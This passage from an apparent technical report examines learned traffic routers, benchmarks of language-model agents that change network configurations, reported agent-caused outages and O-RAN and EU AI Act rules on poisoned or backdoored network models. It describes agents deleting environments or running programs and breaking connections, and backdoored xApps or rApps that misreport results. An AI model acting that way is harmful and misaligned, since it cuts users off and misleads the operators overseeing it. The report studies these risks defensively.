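The other flow is never actually 60, and relying on the forecast leads to an overload two-thirds of the time. DOTE learns from past traffic to avoid such overloads. For each moment in the records, the training program gives the preceding demands to the neural network, which outputs a proposed split. The program then calculates how full the busiest link would have been with the demand that actually came next, and adjusts the neural network's weights to reduce that load.

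Perry and colleagues proved that the method finds the best solution in some standard theoretical models. But training minimises an average over past traffic, so a rare demand that leads to very bad routes has little influence on the result.

Errors in the data can also affect DOTE and a solver differently. If a bug doubles every demand, as in the shadow run, any given split puts twice the load on every link. The best split therefore stays the same, and a solver that minimises maximum link utilisation would still find it. A neural network might choose a different split, since the doubled demands may be larger than any in its training data.

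### Searching for demands that DOTE handles badly

Before using a learned router, an operator can search for the traffic demands on which it does worst. In 2024, Namyar, Schapira and colleagues reported in *End-to-End Performance Analysis of Learning-enabled Systems* that a leading learned traffic-engineering system could perform six times worse than the optimum, which was much worse than its designers had found.

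If the factor of six refers to maximum link utilisation, its effect on users depends on the starting level. A rise from 10% to 60% would cause little or no traffic loss, but a rise from 30% to 180% would badly overload the busiest link.

Karimi, Kakarla and colleagues (2026), in *Heuristic Analysis from Source Code via Symbolic-Guided Optimization*, built a newer search tool, *MetaEase*. For a demand matrix I, it measures

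gap(I) = traffic that the best routing can carry − traffic that the tested method carries.

The tool starts from several demand matrices and changes each in steps to widen the gap. Recomputing the best routing at every step would take too long, so the tool estimates how a small change in demand would affect it. To estimate the effect on the tested method, the tool runs the method on about 100 similar matrices and fits a smooth curve to the results.

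Karimi and colleagues trained DOTE for Abilene until it reached 99.95% accuracy on test data. They compared their tool with other search methods, including the one by Namyar and colleagues. They ran the test on a computer model of the network, without users' traffic. The table gives the largest gap each method found, as a share of the network's total link capacity.

| Search method | Largest gap found |
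|---|---|
| MetaEase | 73.1% |
| Namyar and colleagues' tool | 71.8% |
| Random sampling | 63.0% |
| Simulated annealing | 61.4% |
| Hill climbing | 58.8% |
| Gradient estimated from samples | 58.8% |

DOTE could therefore do very poorly on other demands despite its high accuracy on test data. Since the best routing can't carry more than the total link capacity, a gap of 73% means DOTE carried at most 27% of what the best routing would have.

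Routing methods written by engineers can also perform poorly on some inputs. Microsoft once used a rule called demand pinning, which sends small demands along their shortest paths and finds the best routes for the rest. On some demands, it performed 30% worse than the optimum. On Abilene, MetaEase found a gap from the optimum of about 22% for this rule, less than a third of the gap for DOTE.

A similar search can reveal risks in systems that combine several models. *A Performance Analyzer for a Public Cloud's ML-Augmented VM Allocator* (2025) examined a production system that uses predictions of processor use, memory use and lifetime to assign virtual machines to servers. The search found performance losses up to four times as large as those found by the operator's own evaluation tool.

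### Whether such demands are realistic

The worst demands found for DOTE on Abilene were probably far from ordinary traffic, because the search allowed each demand to reach twice the average link capacity. Karimi and colleagues' tool can restrict a search to likely demands, but they don't report doing so for DOTE.

A gap of 73% also requires the best routing to carry traffic equal to at least 73% of the total link capacity. Traffic uses capacity on every link it crosses, so if the total counts each direction of a link separately, the traffic can cross at most 1/0.73, or about 1.4, links on average. Most of it must therefore have gone between neighbouring routers, whereas much of the traffic on a real WAN travels further.

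Random sampling found a gap for DOTE almost as large as the best search did, so bad demands were probably common within the permitted range. For demand pinning, a search from 30 random starting points found a gap of only 0.5% on the same network. DOTE may have done badly on so many random demands because they were very different from its training data. If so, the search is better evidence of how DOTE behaves outside that data than of hidden weak points in normal use.

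Other comparisons suggest that DOTE can also perform poorly on less extreme demands. *Stable and Fault-Tolerant Decentralized Traffic Engineering* (2025) compared it with a method that uses only current demand. When the aim was to limit the load on the busiest link, the two did about equally well on randomly chosen demands, but DOTE did worse on the demands that differed most from the average in its training data. *FIGRET* (2024) used production WANs and data-centre networks to test a method designed to tolerate bursts. For networks whose traffic changes a lot, it reported 41% to 53.9% fewer serious congestion events caused by bursts than with DOTE. Both papers promote a competing method, but their tests are closer to ordinary operation than an unrestricted search for the worst case.

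In *Learning to Flow (Between Datacenters)* (2026), DOTE's designers still report that learning routes directly from past data can give "robustly high performance" and do better than forecasting demand. This is compatible with the searches, since a method can do well on nearly all recorded traffic and very badly on demands that the records don't contain.

An operator could limit the harm by checking DOTE's routes before installing them. A program can quickly calculate the load on every link from a demand matrix and the proposed traffic split. If some links would be overloaded, the controller could use a conventional solver instead. Karimi and colleagues mention switching to another method when one does badly, as an alternative to keeping spare capacity or dropping traffic. But the check on routes has to use recent demand, so it can't catch an overload caused by a sudden burst. It would also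 approve bad routes if the demand matrix was wrong, so the operator would also need to check the inputs, using a system such as CrossCheck.

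## Language-model agents that make mistaken network changes

A learned router such as DOTE only chooses how to divide traffic among existing paths, but an operations agent may be able to rewrite the routers' configuration and cut off users, even if nobody has planted text to mislead it. Bilal, Crowcroft and colleagues (2026), in *Large Language Models for Agentic NetOps and AIOps*, reviewed 185 papers, standards and other records and found fairly strong evidence about agents that read data and diagnose faults, but much less about agents that change configurations. Most measurements come from modelled or emulated networks with no real users.

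### Repairs that break something else

In *Benchmarking LLM-Driven Network Configuration Repair*, Protogeros, Asadli and colleagues (2026) gave nine models 231 faulty networks to repair. Each network had 20 to 754 routers and up to eight faults. Each model received a map of the network, the routers' configuration files and a list of broken requirements, such as "router A must be able to reach network B". It then had to propose a repair without testing it first.

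The researchers used an analysis program called Batfish to calculate where every router would send traffic after the repair. They counted the broken requirements that the repair restored (F), those that it left broken (U), and those that had worked before and now failed (R). From these they calculated two scores:

fix score = F/(F + U + R)

regression rate = R/(F + U + R)

If 100 requirements are broken and a repair restores 60 of them but breaks 10 others, the fix score is 60/110, or 55%, and the regression rate is 10/110, or 9%. A repair counts as a full success only if it restores everything and breaks nothing. The table gives the results for five of the models.

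| Model | Full successes | Average fix score | Average regression rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 25.5% | 57.8% | 8.6% |
| Claude 4.5 Opus | 24.3% | 44.2% | 3.5% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 24.2% | 55.4% | 11.3% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 18.6% | 47.2% | 13.9% |
| GPT-5 mini | 16.9% | 33.9% | 12.8% |

GPT-5.2 broke roughly one working requirement for every seven it restored, and Claude 4.5 Opus broke one for every thirteen. A low regression rate can also mean that a model achieved little. The small open model GPT-OSS-20B had a regression rate of 2.0% but a fix score of 1.7%, so on average it broke slightly more than it restored.

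These rates are averages over requirements and don't show what share of repairs broke something. An operator deciding whether to let an agent work alone would also need that share, because one bad repair can cut off many users even if the average is low.

The test may also have been harder than real work, because the models had to find every fault at once, whereas an engineer would normally make one change, check the result and continue. The models often repaired some faults and overlooked the rest. Operators in late 2026 can also choose newer models than those tested.

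### Agents that can check their own work

*NetConfArena* (Liu, Xie and colleagues, 2026) tested agents that configured small emulated networks running manufacturers' router software. The agents had up to 20 turns to inspect the routers, enter commands and test the results. The researchers tested four models on 480 tasks, with extended reasoning switched on and off. DeepSeek-V4-Pro with extended reasoning off did best, completing 85.2% of the tasks. The smallest model, Qwen3-8B, completed 4.6% in the same mode.

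Extended reasoning reduced DeepSeek-V4-Pro's completion rate to 73.8%. In some runs the model sent several commands in one turn, received an error message because the interface allowed only one, and gave up without changing anything. That does no harm to a working network, but in another run an agent replaced the addresses it had been given with addresses of its own, which could do serious harm.

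The 85.2% completion rate doesn't measure how often the changes were safe. Hidden tests checked whether each network did what the instructions required, but they checked for unwanted effects only where the instructions explicitly prohibited them. Liu and colleagues acknowledge that a configuration could pass every test and still break connections elsewhere.

### A routing change that cut off the wrong router

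The record of one successful run in *NetConfArena* shows how an agent can arrange one path and cut another. Four routers form a ring, in which Core connects to Aria and Brick, and both of those connect to Eason. Three networks, here called 1, 2 and 3, are attached to Core. The agent had to

- make all traffic for network 1 enter Core through Brick;
- make Brick send traffic for network 2 the long way round, through Eason;
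- make network 3 unreachable from Eason but leave it reachable from Aria and Brick.

The routers used RIP, a routing protocol that chooses the path with the fewest hops and treats 16 hops as unreachable. An engineer can steer traffic by configuring a router to add hops to the distance it announces for a network. The agent made Core add 5 hops when announcing network 1 to Aria. Aria's direct link to Core then counted as 6 hops, so the 3-hop path through Eason and Brick became the shortest.

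For network 3, the agent made Core add 16 hops on the same link to Aria. Aria lost its route to network 3, while Eason, which should have lost its route, still had one through Brick. Core also kept only one such rule for each link and direction, so the new rule replaced the one for network 1, and Aria went back to using its direct link for network 1.

| | Intended | After the mistake | At the end |
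|---|---|---|---|
| Aria's route to network 1 | Through Eason and Brick | Direct to Core | Through Eason and Brick |
| Aria's route to network 3 | Any | None | Direct to Core |
| Eason's route to network 3 | None | Through Brick | None |

Core had accepted the command without an error message. The agent found the mistake because it waited 30 seconds and then checked the routing tables. It removed the new rule, restored the old one and blocked network 3 on Eason instead. It finished on turn 19 of the 20 it was allowed, and the network passed every test.

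On a live network, people behind Aria would have lost access to network 3 until the agent repaired its mistake. The run still received full marks because the tests checked only the final state.

*NetArena* (Zhou, Ruan et al., 2025), a benchmark formerly called NetPress, scores safety separately from task completion and checks it after every step, so an agent can complete a task and still fail on safety because it cut a connection along the way. The five agents tested used GPT-4o and Qwen2.5-72B, which are now old models, and gave correct results in 24% of tasks on average. One unsafe agent assigned wrong addresses and broke working connections. Another deleted a running program, which immediately interrupted its service.

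*NetArena* also shows why small tests can mislead. On one set of 150 tasks, two agents had similar safety rates, but on 2,000 tasks, one was noticeably less safe. If the true rate is 50%, the 95% margin of error is about 8 percentage points with 150 tasks and 2 points with 2,000.

### Correct plans that have gone out of date

An agent can also work out the right change but apply it too late. For example, it may divide a cell's capacity between customers based on the current load, but the load may change before the new division takes effect. *WirelessOpsAgent* (Lu, Zuo and colleagues, 2026) tested this with 600 artificial cases in which some measurements were out of date, missing or contradictory. The agent had to decide whether to apply its plan, wait for new data, retry a failed source or ask an engineer. Applying the plan was right in only 200 cases.

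With Claude Sonnet 4.6, even the safest existing agent design had an unsafe-change rate of 82.2%. The paper's own design reduced this to 10.3% by checking the data behind each plan before allowing the change. One of its rules gives a calculated value the age of its oldest input. If the agent has just calculated a phone's throughput from a signal reading that is 40 seconds old, the result counts as 40 seconds old.

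An operator would probably get a smaller improvement, because the researchers wrote rules to decide the right answer in each case and their agent follows very similar rules in almost the same order. The other designs received the same data and the same definitions of each option, but had no program that enforced them. The result is good evidence that a model shouldn't decide for itself whether its data are recent enough, but real networks will have problems the rules don't cover.

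### Calculating the effect of a change

Formal analysis can find many mistakes before a change reaches any equipment. A program such as Batfish reads the proposed configuration files, calculates the resulting routes and checks them against the requirements. In the four-router example, it could have reported that Aria would lose network 3.

Protogeros and colleagues derived their requirements from a correct version of each network, which an operator with a faulty network may not have. An operator could derive them from the current network instead, but the list would then include any existing mistakes, and checks against that list would also flag every intended change. Only the instructions show that Eason was meant to lose network 3 and that Aria's loss was an error.

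The analysis may also cover only the network's present state. Suppose two links connect a town to the rest of the network, and an agent deletes the configuration for the backup link. Every address is still reachable, so the change passes. The town loses service months later, when the main link fails. Checking for this kind of error means repeating the analysis with links removed. A network with 100 links has 5,051 states in which no more than two links have failed, although some tools can prove a property for all of them without calculating each one. Protogeros and colleagues checked only one state per network, so their results don't include this kind of damage.

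Analysis programs also support only some protocols and can model a router's behaviour incorrectly. If the program had modelled a link as allowing several hop rules, it would not have detected that Core replaced the first rule with the second.

### Trying the change on a copy

An emulated copy runs router software, so it can reveal such quirks. The agent in *NetConfArena* found its mistake this way. If it had worked on a copy first and sent only the finished configuration to the live network, no user would have noticed the mistake. Even then, the order in which the live routers were updated could matter, because traffic might briefly take a wrong path while only some of them had changed.

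A copy of the network is useful for testing only while it matches the live network. Suppose engineers take a damaged link out of service without updating the copy, and an agent then tests a change that moves traffic to that link. The test succeeds because the link still works in the copy, but the same change cuts off users when applied to the live network. An operator can reduce this risk by comparing the copy's configuration and link states with those of the live routers just before each test, and rebuilding the copy if they differ.

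Matching configurations are not enough to reproduce real conditions, however. Zhou and colleagues warn that an emulator doesn't reproduce a real network's missing or noisy measurements, hidden dependencies and mixture of tools. A copy with a few test connections also won't show congestion that appears only with millions of users. The tests in *NetConfArena* don't measure congestion or delay.

### Limiting what an agent can do

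*ANI-Gamut* (Bracciale, Loreti and colleagues, 2026) compared ways of giving an agent access to an emulated network that served many customers. In one task, the agent had to add two sites to a customer's 25-site network, move two and remove one. With an unrestricted command line, it failed in all six runs, setting up about 85% of the required connections each time but never finishing within 40 steps. With an interface that accepted only structured requests for a service, the same model succeeded in all six runs and needed 3 steps.

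The agent used a structured interface to describe the required service. Ordinary software then changed the routers, tested the result and reversed the change if the test failed. Such an interface can carry out only the kinds of change that its programmers anticipated, so it may be unsuitable for an unusual repair. A bug in the software could also affect every change it makes.

The researchers also tested two restricted versions of the command line. The first permitted only configuration commands and let the agent restore a saved configuration. The second also blocked commands known to be destructive. When connecting a new customer, the agent succeeded in 4 of 20 runs without restrictions, 7 with the first version and 11 with the second. With so few runs, these differences could be due to chance.

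No agent damaged another customer's service in the 88 runs. Bracciale and colleagues attribute this to the network, which kept each customer's routes separate, so the experiment can't show whether blocking commands prevents damage. A network with shared settings, such as one list of firewall rules for all customers, would give an agent more opportunity to harm other customers. A change that stops at 85% may also leave some of the customer's own sites disconnected.

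Even 88 runs without damage provide little evidence about rare accidents. If an event doesn't occur in n independent trials, its true rate could still be as high as about 3/n, with 95% confidence, which is 3.4% for 88 runs. The researchers suggest that an agent should damage other services in no more than about one run in 100,000. Demonstrating that would take around 300,000 runs without an accident.

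The agent cut off Aria with an ordinary command that it later used correctly on Eason. A list of permitted commands therefore could not have prevented the mistake without also preventing the repair.

### Human approval and what operators permit

Many operators have a person check an agent's changes before they reach the network. *How Helpful is LLM Assistance in Network Operations?* (2026) describes an earlier proposal in which a model writes a configuration, a program verifies it, and a person then inspects it more slowly. Because the program has already caught the errors that software can find, the engineer can focus on whether the change is what the operator wants.

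An engineer's approval is a weak check if the engineer sees only the changed lines. In the networks that Protogeros and colleagues built, the faults altered 0.44% of the configuration on average but broke 6.8% of the requirements, and almost half in the worst case. An engineer would learn more from a list of the connections that a change adds and removes. Reviewers also miss mistakes when nobody is trying to deceive them. In the study by Dissanayake and colleagues, most of the hidden defects went unrepaired.

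*Deutsche Telekom scales OpenAI across its network* (de Looper, 2026) reports that Deutsche Telekom had moved OpenAI's models from trials into regular use by July 2026, including in network automation. *Deutsche Telekom expands agentic AI from RAN to network-wide automation* (Tomás, 2026) reported in October that the company wanted increasingly autonomous networks but would keep human approval for critical changes.

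How well an approval requirement protects the network depends on which changes count as critical. A rule based on the number of lines or routers changed would miss small edits with large effects. An operator could instead require approval whenever formal analysis predicts that any customer will lose a connection, or can't predict the effect. A staged rollout would limit the harm from mistakes in changes that don't need approval.

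Telefónica Deutschland has completed a trial of agents that design complex services such as 5G slices, according to Telecompaper's *Telefonica Deutschland joins Blue Planet for concept trial of agentic 5G slicing*. The Japanese operator Rakuten Mobile has gone further and uses agents on its real network to diagnose radio faults, carry out remedies and check the outcome, according to a 2026 paper in *6G* by Soldani, Nahi and colleagues, who work there.

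Soldani and colleagues also propose a larger platform to control such agents. It would give each agent an identity, restrict its tools, require stricter checks for riskier changes, keep records and name the person responsible for reversing a change. These controls address many of the failures in the benchmarks, but they say nobody has yet validated the complete platform's safety or performance. They also say that their examples from the real network are neither controlled experiments nor independent audits. The examples show that an operator can run such agents, but not how often the agents make mistakes.

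### Incidents attributed to agents

The best-known incident involved a cloud service rather than a network. In February 2026, the Financial Times reported that Amazon's coding agent, Kiro, had caused a 13-hour interruption at Amazon Web Services (AWS) in December 2025. According to people the newspaper spoke to, engineers had let the agent make changes, and it chose to delete and recreate the environment it was working on.

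Amazon replied that the cause was user error, in the form of misconfigured access controls, and that the same thing could have happened with any developer tool or with manual work. It said the interruption affected only a cost-tracking service in one region. Both accounts can be true, since the agent may have chosen a destructive action that it could carry out only because someone had given it too much access. Amazon's remedy, mandatory peer review for access to live systems, would help in either case.

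Microsoft, Apple and the US Federal Aviation Administration all had outages within days of each other in November 2026. *Eight outages in six days* (Nandlall, 2026) considers whether the cause was a coordinated attack, faster software changes or a problem that people had overlooked for years. Agents may well be one reason software changes faster, but that doesn't show that an agent caused any of these outages.

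People have caused much larger failures. In October 2021, an engineer's command during routine maintenance disconnected Facebook's data centres from each other, and its services were unreachable for about six hours. The company had a program to block such commands, but it failed to block this one because of a bug.

Outages caused by engineers don't show that agents are safer, because engineers also make most of the changes. If engineers made 99% of changes and caused 95% of outages, while agents made the other 1% and caused the other 5%, a change by an agent would be about five times as likely to cause an outage as a change by an engineer. A fair comparison would also account for the difficulty of the changes, since an operator may give agents only the simplest ones.

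The benchmarks don't settle the question either, because neither Protogeros and colleagues nor Liu and colleagues gave the same tasks to human engineers. Engineers might also struggle to repair eight faults in hundreds of routers without running any tests. An operator could collect better evidence by recording who or what proposed each change, how risky it appeared beforehand and whether anyone had to reverse it.

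## Standards and laws on models that control networks

Before letting a model change its network, an operator can consult industry specifications and laws. The specifications are voluntary unless a contract requires them. The main ones for open mobile networks come from the O-RAN ALLIANCE, which AT&T, China Mobile, Deutsche Telekom, NTT DOCOMO and Orange founded in 2018. The European Union's AI Act is legally binding, but its strictest duties probably don't apply to most of the models in the earlier experiments.

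### Thirty-seven threats to machine learning

The Alliance bases its security requirements partly on a threat catalogue, *O-RAN Security Threat Modeling and Risk Assessment* (2025). By March 2025 the catalogue covered more than 160 threats, according to the O-RAN ALLIANCE (2025). Version 5, from December 2024, has 37 entries on machine learning, eight of which are shown in the table.

| Entry | What the attacker does | Likelihood | Risk |
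|---|---|---|---|
| Black-box data poisoning | Puts false data into a source that a model learns from | Medium | High |
| Model parameter poisoning | Edits the file that holds a trained model's parameters | Medium | High |
| Feedback manipulation | Corrupts the feedback from which a working model keeps learning | Medium | High |
| Data evasion | Tampers with the input of a running model | Medium | High |
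| Change to subscribers' service | Alters a model's output so that some subscribers get better or worse service | Medium | High |
| Backdoor via supply chain | Supplies a model with hidden behaviour that a trigger activates | Low | Medium |
| Intellectual property theft | Copies a trained model | Low | Medium |
| Denial of service via side channels | Crafts inputs that use up energy or computing time | Low | Medium |

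The assets at risk in the catalogue include the training data, the trained model, its predictions, the xApps and rApps that use it, and the RIC software. The catalogue also sets out the duties of operators, vendors, cloud providers, integrators, testers and administrators. It has no separate role for whoever trained a model or supplied its data, so it is unclear who should check a purchased model. *Threat Modeling for O-RAN Cyber Risk, Governance, and Accountability* offers a chart for assigning such responsibilities, as a starting point for talks between the companies involved.

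### How the Alliance rates a threat

The Alliance scores severity and likelihood from 1 to 3 and multiplies them. A result of 1 or 2 is a low risk, 3 or 4 a medium risk, and 6 or 9 a high risk. Likelihood depends partly on the access an attacker needs. It is high if the attack can start from the internet, medium if it needs direct access to the system, and low if it needs administrator privileges.

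All 37 entries on machine learning have a severity of 3, so their risk levels differ only by likelihood. The 17 with medium likelihood count as high risks, and the 20 with low likelihood count as medium risks. The usual reason for the likelihood rating is that an attack needs "sophistication" or "high sophistication", but the rating criteria don't define the difference.

Similar attacks can therefore get different ratings. Black-box data poisoning is rated high risk, but a separate entry for an attacker who inserts or modifies training samples is rated medium risk. Klement, Brighente and colleagues (2026) argue more broadly that current vulnerability assessments often rely on subjective manual work and give inconsistent results.

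The severity scale also takes little account of how many people lose service. It rates an interruption of seconds, minutes or hours as low and one of hours or days as medium. It counts affected equipment only for threats to certain parts of the base station. An outage as long as Cloudflare's in November 2025 could be rated low on duration alone.

The Alliance has since revised the method, so some version 5 ratings may have changed. Version 9 records residual risk, which takes existing security requirements into account, and links some AI threats to different assets, according to the O-RAN ALLIANCE's *59 New or Updated O-RAN Technical Documents Released since March 2026* (2026).

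### One poisoned xApp and three possible ratings

Suppose a supplier sells an xApp with a backdoor like the one in MalO-RAN, which deprived a network slice of capacity on an emulated network. Two entries in version 5 fit this attack, but their scores differ. A strict reading of the severity scale leads to a third score, because high severity requires a "complete change" in how the system works, and this xApp harms only one slice.

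| Basis for the rating | Severity | Likelihood | Risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Entry on backdoors via the supply chain | 3 | 1 | 3, medium |
| Entry on poisoning via the supply chain, which can also cause backdoors | 3 | 2 | 6, high |
| Strict severity scale, with the likelihood from the first row | 2 | 1 | 2, low |

A likelihood of 1 is hard to justify by the access criterion. The operator installs the xApp, so the supplier doesn't need administrator privileges on the operator's network. Such attacks may be rare, but that is a separate reason for a low score.

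The O-RAN ALLIANCE acknowledges that severity depends heavily on how an operator uses the system, and advises operators to do their own analysis. For this xApp, that analysis would need to cover which customers use the slice and whether anything outside the model guarantees them capacity.

### Which controls would catch it

The O-RAN ALLIANCE (2026) lists controls that its specifications require. Suppliers must sign their applications, and the operator's service management and orchestration system (SMO) must check the signature. Every delivery must also include a signed list of its software components. Other controls restrict access and protect the links between components. The table applies these controls to the poisoned xApp.

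| Control | Effect |
|---|---|
| Signature check | The xApp passes, because the supplier's signature is genuine |
| List of software components | The xApp passes, because the list doesn't show what the model has learned |
| Access limits | The xApp may still divide capacity, which is its job, but another application may be unable to write the trigger into its input |
| Protected E2 link | An outsider can't forge the trigger on the link, but someone who controls the base station can still send it |
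| Input validation | Range checks can reject a trigger with impossible values, but not one with ordinary values |
| Security logs | Engineers may be able to trace the cause after users have lost capacity |

The signature check would still catch a package that someone altered after the supplier signed it.

The mandatory list also includes data-poisoning prevention, training on adversarial examples, explainable models and combining several models. These help an honest supplier, but a dishonest one could leave them out or apply them to a model it had already poisoned. The Alliance's summary doesn't mention having the operator test a purchased model for triggers before admitting it. That test, or a rule outside the model that guarantees each busy slice some capacity, would address this attack more directly.

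*Zero-Trust Strategies for O-RAN Cellular Networks* makes the related criticism that existing protections mostly secure individual components and lack a trust model for the whole system. The Alliance has been working on this, and according to its July 2026 release, its specifications now meet the "Initial" level of the US government's maturity model for zero trust, an approach in which no user or component is trusted merely because of where it is. The release also strengthens the requirements on unauthorised installation and failed rollbacks. Only the rollback requirements would help an operator that chose to install the poisoned xApp.

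Independent certification doesn't yet fill the gap. The Alliance's first security certificate, introduced in 2026, covers radio units, and the Alliance planned to add only another base-station unit and the SMO that year.

### What two other analyses add

Habler and colleagues' method starts with a particular application instead of a general list of threats. An analyst first works out where the application stores its data, trains its model and makes its decisions. O-RAN allows five such arrangements, depending on the kind of learning and the speed required. The analyst then identifies the access and knowledge that each attack needs, and who has them. Habler and colleagues also compare defences by the privileges and extra computing each requires. They applied the procedure to traffic steering.

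For the poisoned xApp, this method would account for the supplier's control of the data and the training machine, which the catalogue's access criterion does not cover. However, an operator must repeat the work for each application. Habler and colleagues also had to rely partly on common practice, because O-RAN had not yet clearly defined every technical detail. When they wrote, they knew of no study of attacks on machine learning in O-RAN. The Alliance has since added many such threats to its catalogue.

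Riggio (2026), in *Mapping the rApp Attack Surface*, concentrates on rApps, which set policies that xApps then follow. Riggio distinguishes five sources of danger:

- a malicious vendor;
- a vendor whose build system an attacker has taken over;
- a harmless rApp with more access than it needs;
- an attack on the environment in which rApps run;
- an attack through the administrators' management system.

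In the first two cases, every interface behaves correctly, because the rApp uses permissions that the operator granted. Riggio describes a malicious rApp that shifts handover thresholds so slightly that the harm looks like normal variation. It could also misreport results, so that the platform learns worse policies. The over-privileged rApp needs a different remedy, because its access is authorised and monitoring for unusual behaviour can't reliably detect it. The operator has to limit that access before the rApp starts. These scenarios illustrate the risks but don't measure how often they would occur.

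Riggio finds that the specifications don't require deep enough security vetting before an operator admits an rApp, and give too little guidance on limiting each rApp's access to data. Riggio's claim that they don't require cryptographic signing conflicts with the Alliance's 2026 list of mandatory controls, and the Alliance is probably right about its own specifications. The catalogue may have contributed to the confusion. According to its version 5 entries on xApps and rApps, the Alliance has not yet specified any security measures for admitting them, but other entries cite requirements for protecting software packages.

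### What "mandatory" means in a voluntary standard

A supplier must meet the mandatory requirements in an O-RAN specification to claim compliance with it. No law requires an operator to buy compliant products, although an operator can write the requirements into a contract. The threat catalogue contains no requirements, so the O-RAN Alliance reclassified it from a specification to a report.

Products may also have to support a protection that operators can leave off. The catalogue rates interception of one management link as unlikely, assuming that operators turn on encryption, but notes that they can choose not to.

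Publication by an official standards body doesn't change this. In June 2025, ETSI, the European telecoms standards body, published version 3 of the catalogue as *O-RAN Security Threat Modeling and Risk Assessment*, six months after the O-RAN Alliance had finished version 5. The ETSI publication disclaims all warranties, including any about accuracy and completeness.

### Which network models the EU AI Act covers

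The AI Act's main technical duties apply to "high-risk" systems. These include AI systems intended as safety components in the management and operation of critical digital infrastructure. The Act uses another EU law's definition of that infrastructure, which includes public communications networks, data centres, cloud services and content delivery networks.

A safety component is one that performs a safety function, or whose failure endangers people's health and safety or property. For critical infrastructure, the Act's introductory text describes a narrower group of systems that directly protect the infrastructure's physical integrity, or people and property, but that the infrastructure doesn't need to function. One example is a system that controls fire alarms in a cloud computing centre. The text excludes components used solely for cybersecurity.

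The table gives a plausible reading, which a regulator or court might not share.

| Model | High-risk? | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Fire protection in a data centre that runs network software | Probably | It directly protects people and equipment |
| xApp that reserves capacity for emergency calls | Possibly | Its failure could endanger people, but the protection may be too indirect |
| xApp that divides capacity between commercial services | Probably not | It improves performance and has no safety function |
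| Model that chooses routes, such as DOTE | Probably not | The same |
| Firewall or intrusion detector | Probably not | Its only purpose is cybersecurity |
| Operations agent | Depends on its intended purpose | It might repair billing software or an emergency-call service |

The category therefore excludes some models that could disrupt service for millions of people. An operator that buys an xApp sold for general use and later uses it to protect emergency calls may take on the supplier's duties, because it has changed the xApp's purpose.

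### What the Act requires, and from when

The supplier of a high-risk system must manage its risks throughout its life, keep technical records and design it so that people can oversee it. The training data must be relevant, sufficiently representative and, as far as possible, complete and free of errors. The system must also cope with errors and faults, for example by having a backup. Where appropriate, it must include measures to prevent, detect and respond to data poisoning, poisoned pretrained components and inputs designed to mislead the model. If the system keeps learning after it is put into use, the supplier must limit the risk that biased outputs become its future inputs.

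An operator that uses such a system must follow the supplier's instructions, keep the system's logs for at least six months and assign people to oversee it. Breaking these rules can lead to fines of up to €15 million or 3% of worldwide annual turnover. For a large company, the limit is the higher of the two.

For critical infrastructure, suppliers assess their own compliance without an outside examiner. A dishonest supplier could therefore declare that a poisoned model complies, just as it could sign the model's package. Unlike a signature, the declaration comes with records that regulators can demand and penalties if it is false.

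The original Act applied these duties from 2 August 2026. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed postponing them, to 2 December 2027 at the latest for this category, because the supporting technical standards were late. The Act as amended in 2026 sets the binding date, and operators can check it on EUR-Lex, the EU's official legal database. Under the original Act, systems in use before the starting date came under these duties only if their design later changed significantly, with an exception for public authorities.

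The EU's NIS2 directive, through national laws, requires telecoms operators to manage cybersecurity risks, including those from suppliers. Operators must give an early warning of a significant incident within 24 hours and a fuller notice within 72. These duties can cover a poisoned xApp even if the AI Act doesn't treat it as high-risk.

### Objections to stricter checks

Checks could slow down a control loop that has to act within a second. *Toward a Multi-Layer Defence Framework for Securing Near-Real-Time Operations in Open RAN* (2026) reports that its protections added less than 80 milliseconds with 500 phones. A delay of that size would be too long for the fastest xApps. Signature checks and searches for triggers avoid this delay because they can be done before the xApp starts work.

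Another objection is that operators have more basic weaknesses to fix first. When the O-RAN ALLIANCE polled its operator members in early 2025, their security priorities included encryption, certificates, cloud security and product certification, but not the security of AI models specifically. This order is reasonable, since an attacker who can forge messages on an open link doesn't need to poison a model. But securing the link doesn't protect an operator if its own supplier delivers a poisoned model.

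Vendors may worry that deep vetting will expose their trade secrets or slow the open market that O-RAN was meant to create. Riggio replies that openness and security can support each other, and proposes certifying rApps before they reach operators. An independent laboratory could test a sealed model in a simulator and report the results without publishing the model's design. At least one large vendor, Ericsson, accepts part of this case. Its *AI/ML Cyber Security* supports risk assessments throughout a model's development and use, and compliance with security standards.

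Companies can also fairly object to legal duties that take effect before the standards explaining them are ready, which was the Commission's reason for proposing the delay. But some of the work doesn't depend on those standards. A supplier can already record where its training data came from, and an operator can test whether its network keeps working when a model is switched off.
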